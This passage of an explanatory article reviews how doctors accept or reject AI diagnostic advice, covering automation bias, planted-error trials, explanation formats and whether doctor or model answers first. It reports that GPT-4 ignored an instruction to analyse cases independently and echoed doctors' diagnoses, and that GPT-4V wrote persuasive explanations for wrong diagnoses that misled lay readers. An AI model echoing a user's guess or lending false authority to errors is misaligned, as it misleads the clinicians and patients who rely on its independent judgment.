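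The tool chose its answers without seeing the doctors', so its agreement was independent. It agreed with the doctors in 473 of the 521 decisions they got right (91%) and in at most 44 of the 215 they got wrong (20%). Doctors' first answers that matched the tool's were therefore right at least 91% of the time, compared with 71% for all first answers. The doctors had good reason to be more confident when the tool agreed, at least on exam-style questions that it answered well. Chanda and colleagues had included only questions for which the tool rated the relevant material it found as sufficient, and cases in a clinic are not filtered this way.

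People also take longer to decide when they are contradicted. In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, the final choice took about 4.7 seconds after disagreement and 2.6 seconds after agreement, according to their statistical model. None of the diagnoses in that experiment counted as correct, so it couldn't test whether the extra time led to better choices. A few seconds would be enough for the junior doctor to wonder about the ECG, but not to open the old file.

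Steering removes many of these chances. In the invented example, the independent model disagrees with 32 of the doctor's 40 wrong diagnoses, and the steered model with only 10. But when the steered model does disagree, the doctor should take it at least as seriously as disagreement from the independent model, because the prompt favoured the doctor's diagnosis. If the junior doctor writes "probably muscular" and the model still lists a heart attack first, the doctor should not delay the troponin test.

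## Why wrong advice is accepted

People sometimes follow wrong advice even when they have evidence against it. Psychologists studied this in aircraft cockpits long before doctors had language models. Pilots rely on automated systems that are usually right, and they also have instruments that can show when those systems are wrong. A junior doctor using a language model is in a similar position, since information in the patient's file, such as last year's ECG, can show that the model's reply is wrong.

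### Errors of omission and commission

People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow an aid's wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it. Suppose the model replies that slight ECG changes are common at the patient's age and recommends painkillers. The junior doctor makes a commission error if he or she follows this advice and sends the patient home. The doctor makes an omission error if he or she never thinks of a troponin test because the reply didn't mention it.

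*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

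| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the overall score even though it caused new errors. Judging by the averages, it added about eleven correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and led to about six fewer on the other twelve. But the score counts every event equally. If one of the twelve had been an engine fire, a net gain of about five correct responses would not have made up for getting it wrong.

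Pilots made the same kind of mistake as the students in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other signs of a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Doctors who say they always check a model's answer may be just as sincere, yet fail to do so in practice.

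### Why people check less

One reason people accept wrong advice is that they are busy with other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automated aids and found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. The students in Skitka's experiment had this problem because the joystick task never stopped and a gauge left the red zone after ten seconds even if nobody had responded. A doctor who reads a model's reply between a phone call and the next patient has the same problem.

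Some commission errors have causes other than distraction. A person may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, or may see the contradiction and decide that the aid is more likely to be right. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own understanding of the situation before they doubt the computer. A junior doctor who notices that the model's reply doesn't fit the ECG could do the same, especially if the reply sounds more knowledgeable than they feel.

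People also learn to trust an aid that has been right before. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

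The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience probably made the wrong suggestions easier to spot, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so it's unclear how much of the drop was due to trust gained from those cases.

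Skitka's students on average underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. A feeling that the aid had taken over the job may have mattered more than trust in its accuracy. Students who agreed that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They answered that question after the task, so some may have been rationalizing what they had done.

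Skitka compares this to the way people put less effort into shared tasks. If that is right, adding a second person may not help much. In a further experiment with 144 students, pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference either. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, but still an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training.

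Checking also takes time, and doctors find fewer errors per check as the tool improves. Suppose it takes three minutes to check a reply. If the tool is wrong in 30% of replies, the doctor finds one error for every ten minutes of checking. If it is wrong in 1%, finding one takes five hours. A busy doctor could reasonably stop checking long before then.

Doctors can check a tool less and still accept fewer errors if the tool is accurate enough. If they catch 90% of the errors made by a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, they accept an error in 3% of consultations. If they catch none of the errors made by a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, they accept an error in 1%. A tool with accuracy between these two may be more dangerous, because doctors may trust it even though it still needs checking. If it is wrong 10% of the time and doctors catch half of its errors, they accept an error in 5% of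 consultations.

The effort needed to check depends on the error. Skitka's students only had to glance at another part of the screen. The junior doctor has to open an old file to learn that the ECG changes are new. To find out whether the model has left a diagnosis off its list, the doctor has to think through the whole case again, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Omissions are therefore probably harder to catch than wrong statements the doctor can look up.

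### Doctors trained to expect errors

A trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of language models would still follow the models' wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They ran the trial from June to August 2025, and their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later appeared in *NEJM AI*.

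Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, along with ordinary references. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three vignettes. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Doctors could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician.

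Three physicians scored the answers with a rubric, without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given advice with planted errors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given planted errors and 90.5% in the other group.

This average understates the effect on the cases that contained errors. If the planted errors did no harm in the three sound cases, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. Scores also varied more among doctors who received flawed advice, as one would expect if they did well on some cases and badly on others. The planted errors could not affect any doctors who ignored the recommendations, so the loss among those who read them was probably larger still.

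The trial provides much less evidence about the harm such errors would do in a clinic, because half of the cases contained one. If a tool made similar errors in one case out of 20, the same loss per flawed case would lower the average by only about 1.4 points. But the loss per flawed case might be larger, because doctors have less reason to check when errors are rare.

The 14-point difference combines the harm done by the planted errors with the help that doctors in the comparison group got from sound recommendations on the same cases. Including a group with no recommendations would have separated these effects. The doctors with flawed advice might even have done better overall than they would have without any, since doctors without a model scored only 42.6% in the other Pakistani trial. This comparison is loose because the two trials tested different doctors and may have used different cases.

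The trial shows that a substantial problem remains after 20 hours of training. It does not show that the course was useless, because every doctor had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but a score can't show whether a doctor failed to check the model's advice or checked it carefully and still believed it. A doctor who didn't check needs a reason to do so, while one who checked and was still misled needs more medical knowledge.

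### How the form of an answer affects acceptance

An explanation could help a doctor catch an error by showing where the model went wrong, or it could make the error more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting a model's answer. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience, to type in their own diagnoses for 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan.

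One group worked without a model. The other three saw answers that GPT-4 had written in advance, including some that were wrong. One of these groups received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another received a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third received a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

| Form of the answer | Model's diagnosis right | Radiologists followed it when it was right | Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | Gain over radiologists without a model |
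|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the step-by-step argument produced a statistically significant gain. Radiologists who saw it followed nearly all the right answers and fewer than a third of the wrong ones, while those who saw a list followed most of the wrong ones too.

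Spitzer and colleagues think that readers can test a step-by-step argument, while a list of five diagnoses can look complete. They cite older research in which people shown a branching diagram of possible causes failed to notice when some were missing. The lists and the arguments were both about 200 words long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

The result is less certain than the table makes it look. The model was wrong in only four cases when it gave a step-by-step argument, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, so a few unusually tempting errors could have produced much of the gap. The researchers also counted every match with the model's wrong answer as following it, although the radiologists may have reached some of those diagnoses without help.

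Asking the model to reason step by step also made it more accurate, which helped the radiologists in that group regardless of what they thought of the argument. The step-by-step format still did best after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right. But in the cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step argument, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, compared with 77.6% without a model. This comparison excludes the cases where the format changed whether the model was right, but it gives no reason to prefer an argument to a list.

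Other experiments suggest that explanations may not protect clinicians from wrong advice. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, which was not a significant improvement. The timing of an explanation may also matter. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model's explanation when they saw it before forming their own view.

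A doctor can check the claims about the patient in a model's step-by-step argument, even if the argument doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If the argument given to the junior doctor is that the ECG changes are harmless because they are old, the doctor can open last year's tracing and find that they are new. If the model only answers "muscle strain", the doctor has no such claim to check.

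### Wrong suggestions in a live consultation

In the studies above, the doctors received the facts of each case. The 13 Spanish family doctors who held spoken consultations with simulated patients had to gather the facts themselves. A tool showed them suggestions in about half of the consultations. In the others, Cusacovich and colleagues ran the tool where the doctors could not see it, which let them count how often a doctor reached the same wrong diagnosis as the tool without its influence.

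When the tool's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened even if the suggestion had been hidden, because some cases mislead both doctors and models.

The remaining difference may reflect over-reliance, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 37, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The visible tool also increased agreement with right suggestions, which doctors matched in 52% of all consultations when they could see them and 39% when they couldn't. For wrong suggestions, the figures were 21% and 16%.

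The tool seemed to help most in the hardest cases and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter, where it lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Doctors who already have the right answer can only lose by changing it, which could explain the harm. The drop could also come from how the researchers defined easy cases, which was as those the unassisted doctors got right. Some of those doctors were probably lucky, so a second group would tend to do worse on the same cases even without a tool. The researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

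A much larger trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copied a model. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested the chatbot PreA at two hospitals in western China, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Patients in two of the three groups talked to PreA before their appointment, some with a staff member's help. PreA asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report containing a medical history, suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses. In the third group, the specialist saw only the patient's age and sex.

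The researchers then trained a program to tell the specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on the others, using a sample of 876 notes. If the specialists had been copying the reports, the two sets of notes should have looked different. The program scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what random guessing would score with that mix of notes. The number of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ significantly between the two sets.

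Tao and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial was designed to prevent copying. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so they could not paste it into their notes, and they spent about 15 seconds on it.

The test also can't show how specialists responded to the chatbot's errors, because nobody planted any or measured how often real errors in the reports reached the notes. If a specialist adopted one wrong diagnosis in every 50 reports, the notes as a whole would look much the same.

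Blinded reviewers found that the report and the specialist's notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and clearly disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. Both may usually have been right, or the specialists may often have followed the report. The researchers would have needed hidden reports on the patients in the third group, like the hidden suggestions in the Spanish study, to distinguish between these explanations.

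Some signs suggest that the reports did influence the specialists. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. Consultations after a PreA report were also shorter, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. The specialists may have asked fewer routine questions, or they may also have left out questions that would have revealed evidence against the suggested diagnosis.

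The trial therefore doesn't contradict the experiments with planted errors. Unlike the vignettes, though, it had a patient in the room. A specialist who doubts a suggestion can ask the patient one more question, which takes much less effort than rereading a case or searching the literature. Real clinics may have more distractions than an experiment and still make some errors easier to catch.

### What it costs to reject good advice

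Over-reliance is only half of the account. A doctor who distrusts every suggestion will never follow a wrong one, but will also keep every mistake that the tool could have corrected. Advice changes the number of right diagnoses only when the doctor and the tool disagree and one of them is right:

net gain = (cases where the doctor is wrong and the tool is right × share in which the doctor switches) − (cases where the doctor is right and the tool is wrong × share in which the doctor switches)

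In an invented example, doctors working alone are right in 750 of 1,000 cases. The tool is right in 200 of the 250 cases that the doctors get wrong, and wrong in 50 of the 750 that they get right. If the doctors switch to the tool's answer in 50% of those 200 cases and 40% of those 50, they correct 100 mistakes and make 20 new ones, so they end up right in 830 cases.

If the doctors had accepted every answer from the model, they would have been right in 900 cases. Over-reliance led to 20 fewer right diagnoses, and under-reliance led to 100 fewer. A study that measured only how often doctors followed wrong advice would have found a rate of 40% and missed the larger problem of under-reliance.

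It could also lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a warning makes these doctors more cautious, and they follow 20% of the wrong advice instead of 40%, but also only 40% of the good advice instead of 50%. They now correct 80 mistakes and make 10 new ones. The warning has halved over-reliance, but the doctors are right in 820 cases, slightly fewer than before.

Whether doctors should accept more advice depends on the tool. The table applies the same switching rates of 50% and 40% to three hypothetical tools. One of them, the steered tool, tends to repeat what the doctor suspects, so it rarely contradicts a right diagnosis but also corrects fewer wrong ones.

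| Right diagnoses out of 1,000 | Strong tool | Steered tool | Weak tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Doctor ignores the tool | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Doctor switches in 50% and 40% | 830 | 792 | 720 |
| Doctor always accepts | 900 | 830 | 650 |
| Doctor switches only when the tool is right | 950 | 850 | 850 |

The same doctors do worse with the weak tool than alone, and would do worse still if they accepted all its advice. The steered tool does little harm, but even a doctor who judged its answers perfectly could gain only 100 cases. In every column, doctors do best by telling good advice from bad. A doctor who always accepts the tool's advice catches none of its errors and is exactly as accurate as the tool.

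Gains and losses can be counted the same way in Skitka's experiment, where eleven responses were gained and six lost. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answering dermatology questions corrected 110 answers and changed 17 from right to wrong. Both tools were right far more often than wrong, and both groups gained overall. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases for one group, which made the losses large by design.

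Under-reliance also appears in studies with real doctors. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, including the group that was best at judging its answers. Those radiologists rejected between 6% and 9% of its right answers. They also overrode about 70% of its wrong ones, but the published rates imply that they often replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

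The pattern extends beyond language models. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One possible cause it names is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. It says this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Some of that resistance may be sensible, because experts can't know from a tool's score on tidy cases how it will do with the next patient.

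Counting correct diagnoses also leaves out how each error affects the patient. If the model wrongly suggests a heart attack and the junior doctor follows it, the patient has an unnecessary blood test. A patient with a heart attack goes home with painkillers if the model wrongly suggests a strain and the doctor follows it, or if the model rightly suggests a heart attack and the doctor rejects it. So the doctor can fairly readily accept advice to test for a dangerous condition, but should check the old ECG before accepting advice that the test is unnecessary.

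## Whether the doctor or the model answers first

Doctors can try to protect themselves from wrong advice by reaching their own diagnosis before they read the model's. But they may then include that diagnosis in the prompt, and the model may anchor on it, which is the content steering that Lopez and colleagues measured. If the model answers first, the doctor may anchor on its answer.

If the junior doctor reads the model's list before looking at the ECG, and the list begins with a muscle strain, the slight changes on the tracing may look harmless. Whether the doctor or the model answers first, the first opinion may shape the second, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

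In a third arrangement, the doctor and the model answer separately. The doctor writes down some diagnoses and next steps but leaves them out of the prompt, so the model answers from the findings alone. The doctor then compares the two lists, perhaps with the model's help. This keeps their initial opinions independent, but a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to give it up.

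### An early experiment with X-rays

Radiologists showed that reluctance in an experiment from before ChatGPT. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists an image-recognition system and asked them which of 33 possible findings each of 40 dog X-rays showed. One group saw the system's answers together with the X-ray. The other had to record provisional answers before revealing the system's, and could then revise their own. The system worked only from the image, so the second group was using the third arrangement.

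The radiologists who answered first agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They rated the system less useful, although answering first did not slow them down.

Radiologists who saw the system's answers immediately agreed with it more. This helped them because the system was more accurate than they were, but only slightly, because they also followed more of its mistakes. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made little difference. The researchers deliberately chose many X-rays on which experts disagreed and took the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as the right answer, so some of the "mistakes" are debatable.

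### A trial of both orders with a language model

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with GPT-4. They gave the model a long set of hidden instructions for working with a doctor, but did not retrain it. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, had an hour for up to six vignettes. The vignettes and scoring rubric were the same ones Goh and colleagues had used.

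In the model-first group, doctors pasted in the vignette and read the model's analysis before giving their own. In the doctor-first group, they answered using ordinary references such as UpToDate, then pasted in the vignette and their answers. The model had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, then to show where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticize each diagnosis. Doctors could discuss the case with it before submitting their final answers.

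| | Model first | Doctor first | Conventional resources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 27 | 43 | the same 43, before using the model |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% | 75% |

Both groups scored significantly above 75%. After adjustment, the model-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the doctor-first group, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. That difference is not significant, but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful advantage or a small disadvantage when the model answers first.

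No separate group worked without the model, so the 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctor-first group, who then revised them. Their gain of about 7 points therefore includes any improvement from looking at the case again. They also knew they would get a second attempt and may have put less effort into the first. But the doctors without GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial had a median of 74% on the same vignettes, so the baseline is probably about right.

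It is less clear how the doctors compared with the model alone. Everett and colleagues put the model's score at 90% in their summary and 87% in their results, and also give a median of 89.5%. All these figures describe 30 of the model's replies. The model may have deserved a higher score, because the graders counted only the first three of its seven suggested next steps and nobody had told it to put the best ones first. On average, neither group of doctors outscored the model.

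The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial gained much more than those in Goh and colleagues' trial, whose scores rose by only 2 points with GPT-4. One likely reason is that Everett and colleagues told every doctor to paste in the whole vignette, and the model then covered all parts of the task without further prompting. This supports the earlier explanation that doctors left to themselves use the model for too little of the task. But the doctors in Everett's trial also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's.

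### Diagnoses and next steps

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. The model-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these decisions (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups did about equally well at listing the findings for and against each diagnosis. The diagnosis and next steps carry only four of the rubric's 19 points, so the 8.9-point gap changes the total score by less than two percentage points.

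These decisions matter most to the patient, so the result deserves attention, but it is not firmly established. It was one of several secondary outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The statistical model used for the overall scores allowed for each doctor having completed several cases, but the simpler test used for this comparison apparently did not, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

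The doctor-first group's answers show what the model's advice changed. After reading it, doctors scored higher on the actionable decisions in 52 cases and lower in 12 (8%). The improvements added 102 points and the declines subtracted 13. In eight cases a doctor went from no points to all four, which a second look alone would rarely achieve. In 11 of the 12 declines the doctor lost only one point, though that could mean ordering a less useful test instead of the right one.

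There is no matching figure for the model-first group, because those doctors never recorded what they thought before they saw the model's answer. Some of them may have abandoned a correct diagnosis and no one could tell, so the 8% can't show which order does more harm. Similarly, a doctor in a clinic who always reads the model's answer first couldn't check afterwards how often it changed their mind for the worse.

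### How independent the model's answer was

After reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues suspected that the model had ignored the instruction to work independently. For 29 sets of answers from the doctor-first group, they checked how many of each doctor's three diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list. They then compared the same doctors' diagnoses with lists the model had written for the model-first group, before it saw any doctor's opinion.

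| All of the doctor's suggestions appeared in the model's answer | Model had seen them | Model had not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| Next steps | 52% | 24% |

The 48% is 14 replies out of 29, and the 3% is a single reply. The model's list had five places, so when it repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses, it had room for only two others. The sample covers two of the six vignettes, and another model judged whether two phrases meant the same thing, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

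This may be why the doctor-first group did worse on the actionable decisions, since a model that repeats the doctor's list offers fewer new ideas. The trial can't confirm this, because Everett and colleagues report no scores that would show whether the model's replies in that group were worse or just closer to what the doctors had already written. The doctors may also have stuck to their first answers, as the radiologists did, or the other group may have done better simply by following a model that was usually right.

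Nearly all the doctors in both groups (96% and 97%) said seeing the model's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. In the doctor-first group, some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas repeated. These doctors were also more likely to address the model as a colleague, with remarks such as "Yes, that is a great thought".

The doctor-first group was therefore not a fair test of answering separately. Six doctors did not always follow the instructions, and one of the errors was to paste in the vignette without their own answers, which may have brought a few of them closer to answering separately. Pasting in the vignette alone is enough to keep the model's first answer independent, provided that the suspected diagnosis doesn't appear earlier in the conversation.

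### Skin photographs and fluent explanations

The strongest evidence against letting AI answer first comes from a dermatology experiment with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Xu, Hu and colleagues reported it in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in August 2026.

The members of the public looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin conditions, without any patient history. An image-recognition system also diagnosed every photograph. It was wrong on exactly two of the 12 shown to each member of the public, and on two or three of the 12 shown to each physician.

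Each participant saw the system's diagnosis in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with a heat map of the important areas, with similar photographs, or with a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the other system's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, even when it was wrong.

In one such case, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. The explanation described something visible in the photograph, so a reader without medical training had little reason to doubt it.

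Among members of the public, written explanations increased the effect of both right and wrong advice.

| Change in the public's accuracy, in points | Diagnosis and confidence level only | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the system was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the system was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Over all 12 photographs | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The explanations still did slightly better overall because the system was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people followed the system just as much when it was less accurate, the explanations would do more harm than the bare diagnosis once it was wrong in more than about 42% of cases. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may also have made its tone especially confident, and it is uncertain how far a more hesitant explanation would have the same effect.

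The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the system was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them. Orson Xu told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians' unaided accuracy was too low to fall much. They put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of the photographs when working alone, and for about 33% with the system's help. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another scores zero both times, so physicians could easily follow bad advice without it showing in the results. The medical students who did the same task relied on the system more than the physicians did, which is somewhat better evidence that experience helps.

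Physicians were also no more accurate with written explanations than with the diagnosis alone. Their scores rose by 17.7 points with explanations and 25.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. But DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had explanations, which could help a doctor decide whether to ask for a specialist's opinion.

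Other evidence suggests that a tool's citations can mislead doctors even when they have answered first. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were wrong at first switched to the tool's right answer 34% of the time if its citation did not support that answer and 77% of the time if it did. But when the physicians were right and the tool was wrong, a citation supporting the tool's answer reduced the share who kept their own from 92% to 35%. The last two rates come from small groups, since the doctor was right and the tool wrong in only 48 decisions.

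### Deference when the AI went first

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned the order. In half the conditions, people answered alone and then again with the system's diagnosis on the screen. In the others, people saw the diagnosis from the start, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the diagnosis hidden.

The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of final answers in either group. Physicians who answered first scored 2.0 points lower than those who saw the AI's answer first, with a confidence interval from 9.1 points lower to 5.0 higher. The warning about letting AI go first is based instead on the number of "deferential" participants in each order. The researchers called participants deferential if they got every photograph wrong that the system got wrong.

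Among the public, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19 points higher. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment, and the adjusted figure for physicians was 12 points, with a confidence interval from about −4 to 29. With about 19 physicians in each of the eight conditions, the experiment was unlikely to show whether the order affects physicians. The result for the public is more convincing because deference was higher with the AI first for all four ways of presenting the diagnosis.

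The measure can also count physicians as deferential when they ignored the system. Suppose a physician ignores the system and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph. About three-quarters of the time, this physician would still misdiagnose all of the two or three photographs that the system got wrong, and so count as deferential. A high share of "deferential" physicians may therefore partly reflect how hard the photographs were. Less accurate physicians would also be more likely to count as deferential, which could explain why deferential physicians did worse when they worked alone. Xu and colleagues present that result as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

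Descriptions of this result vary in strength, and the published summary, which Stanford lists among a researcher's publications, fits the evidence best. It says only that presenting the AI's suggestion first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The summary of the 2025 version claims that this order led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. Columbia University reported especially strong deference among physicians, apparently referring to the 19-point difference, which was not significant.

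### Why the two studies give different advice

Neither Everett and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the two orders. Everett and colleagues did find an advantage on the most important decisions when the model answered first, while Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

| | Everett and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, physicians |
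|---|---|---|
| Task | Written cases, mostly for internal medicine doctors | Skin photographs, for primary care physicians |
| Doctors alone | 75% | 11.5% |
| AI alone | 87–90% | about 79% |
| AI saw the doctor's answer when the doctor went first | Yes | No |
| Overall difference between the orders | 3.0 points in favor of AI first, not significant | 2.0 points in favor of AI first, not significant |
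| Basis for the advice | Score for diagnosis and next steps | Failure to correct the AI's errors |

The percentages can't be compared between the columns because the scoring methods differ. Everett and colleagues scored all cases together, including the many in which the model did well, and a doctor who copied a good answer would have earned full marks. Xu and colleagues made sure every participant saw some wrong diagnoses and looked at those cases separately, so a doctor who deferred to even a generally good model would have done badly on them.

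Whether deferring more helps doctors on average depends on how the tool's accuracy compares with theirs. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 cases, doctors with the strong tool switched to its answer in 50% of the cases where this corrected a mistake and 40% of those where it created one, and they ended up right in 830 cases. Suppose seeing the tool's answer first raises both rates by 30 percentage points, to 80% and 70%. The doctors would then be right in 875 cases. With the weak tool, which was less accurate than the doctors, the same increase would lower the total from 720 to 690.

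If having the model answer first raises both rates equally, it improves average accuracy when the model is more accurate than the doctor and lowers it when the model is less accurate. This fits the results so far, since the AI outperformed the people in all three experiments and having it answer first did at least as well overall. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about a tool that is less accurate than its user, which can happen when the patient is unusual or the doctor specializes in the relevant field. A doctor might sensibly accept a slightly lower average to catch more of the dangerous errors.

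The clearest evidence of harm also comes from the members of the public in Xu and colleagues' experiment, who are a poor guide to doctors because they had no medical training to check the explanations against. The physicians in that experiment worked from photographs alone, outside their specialty, while most of the doctors in the other trial worked on the kind of case they see every day.

Lastly, "doctor first" meant different things in different experiments. The image-recognition system never saw the physicians' answers, so answering first protected the physicians' judgment without affecting the AI. GPT-4 did see the doctors' answers and often repeated them, so part of its disadvantage in the doctor-first group may have come from seeing those answers rather than from the order itself. Testing this would require a group in which doctors answer first but the model gets only the case.

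Until someone runs that trial, the third arrangement is a reasonable choice when the doctor has time. The junior doctor would write down "muscle strain", paste in the findings with both ECGs, and read the model's list. If a heart attack is first on the list, the doctor knows that the suspicion of a strain did not influence the model, and has a written diagnosis to test against the new ECG changes.

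## Whether doctors question a machine less than a colleague

A common worry is that a junior doctor would ask a consultant for reasons but accept a language model's answer without question. The trials with planted errors can't show whether this is true, because no doctor in them received the same wrong advice from a person. Doctors also follow bad advice from each other, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence of special trust in machines until someone measures the rate for colleagues.

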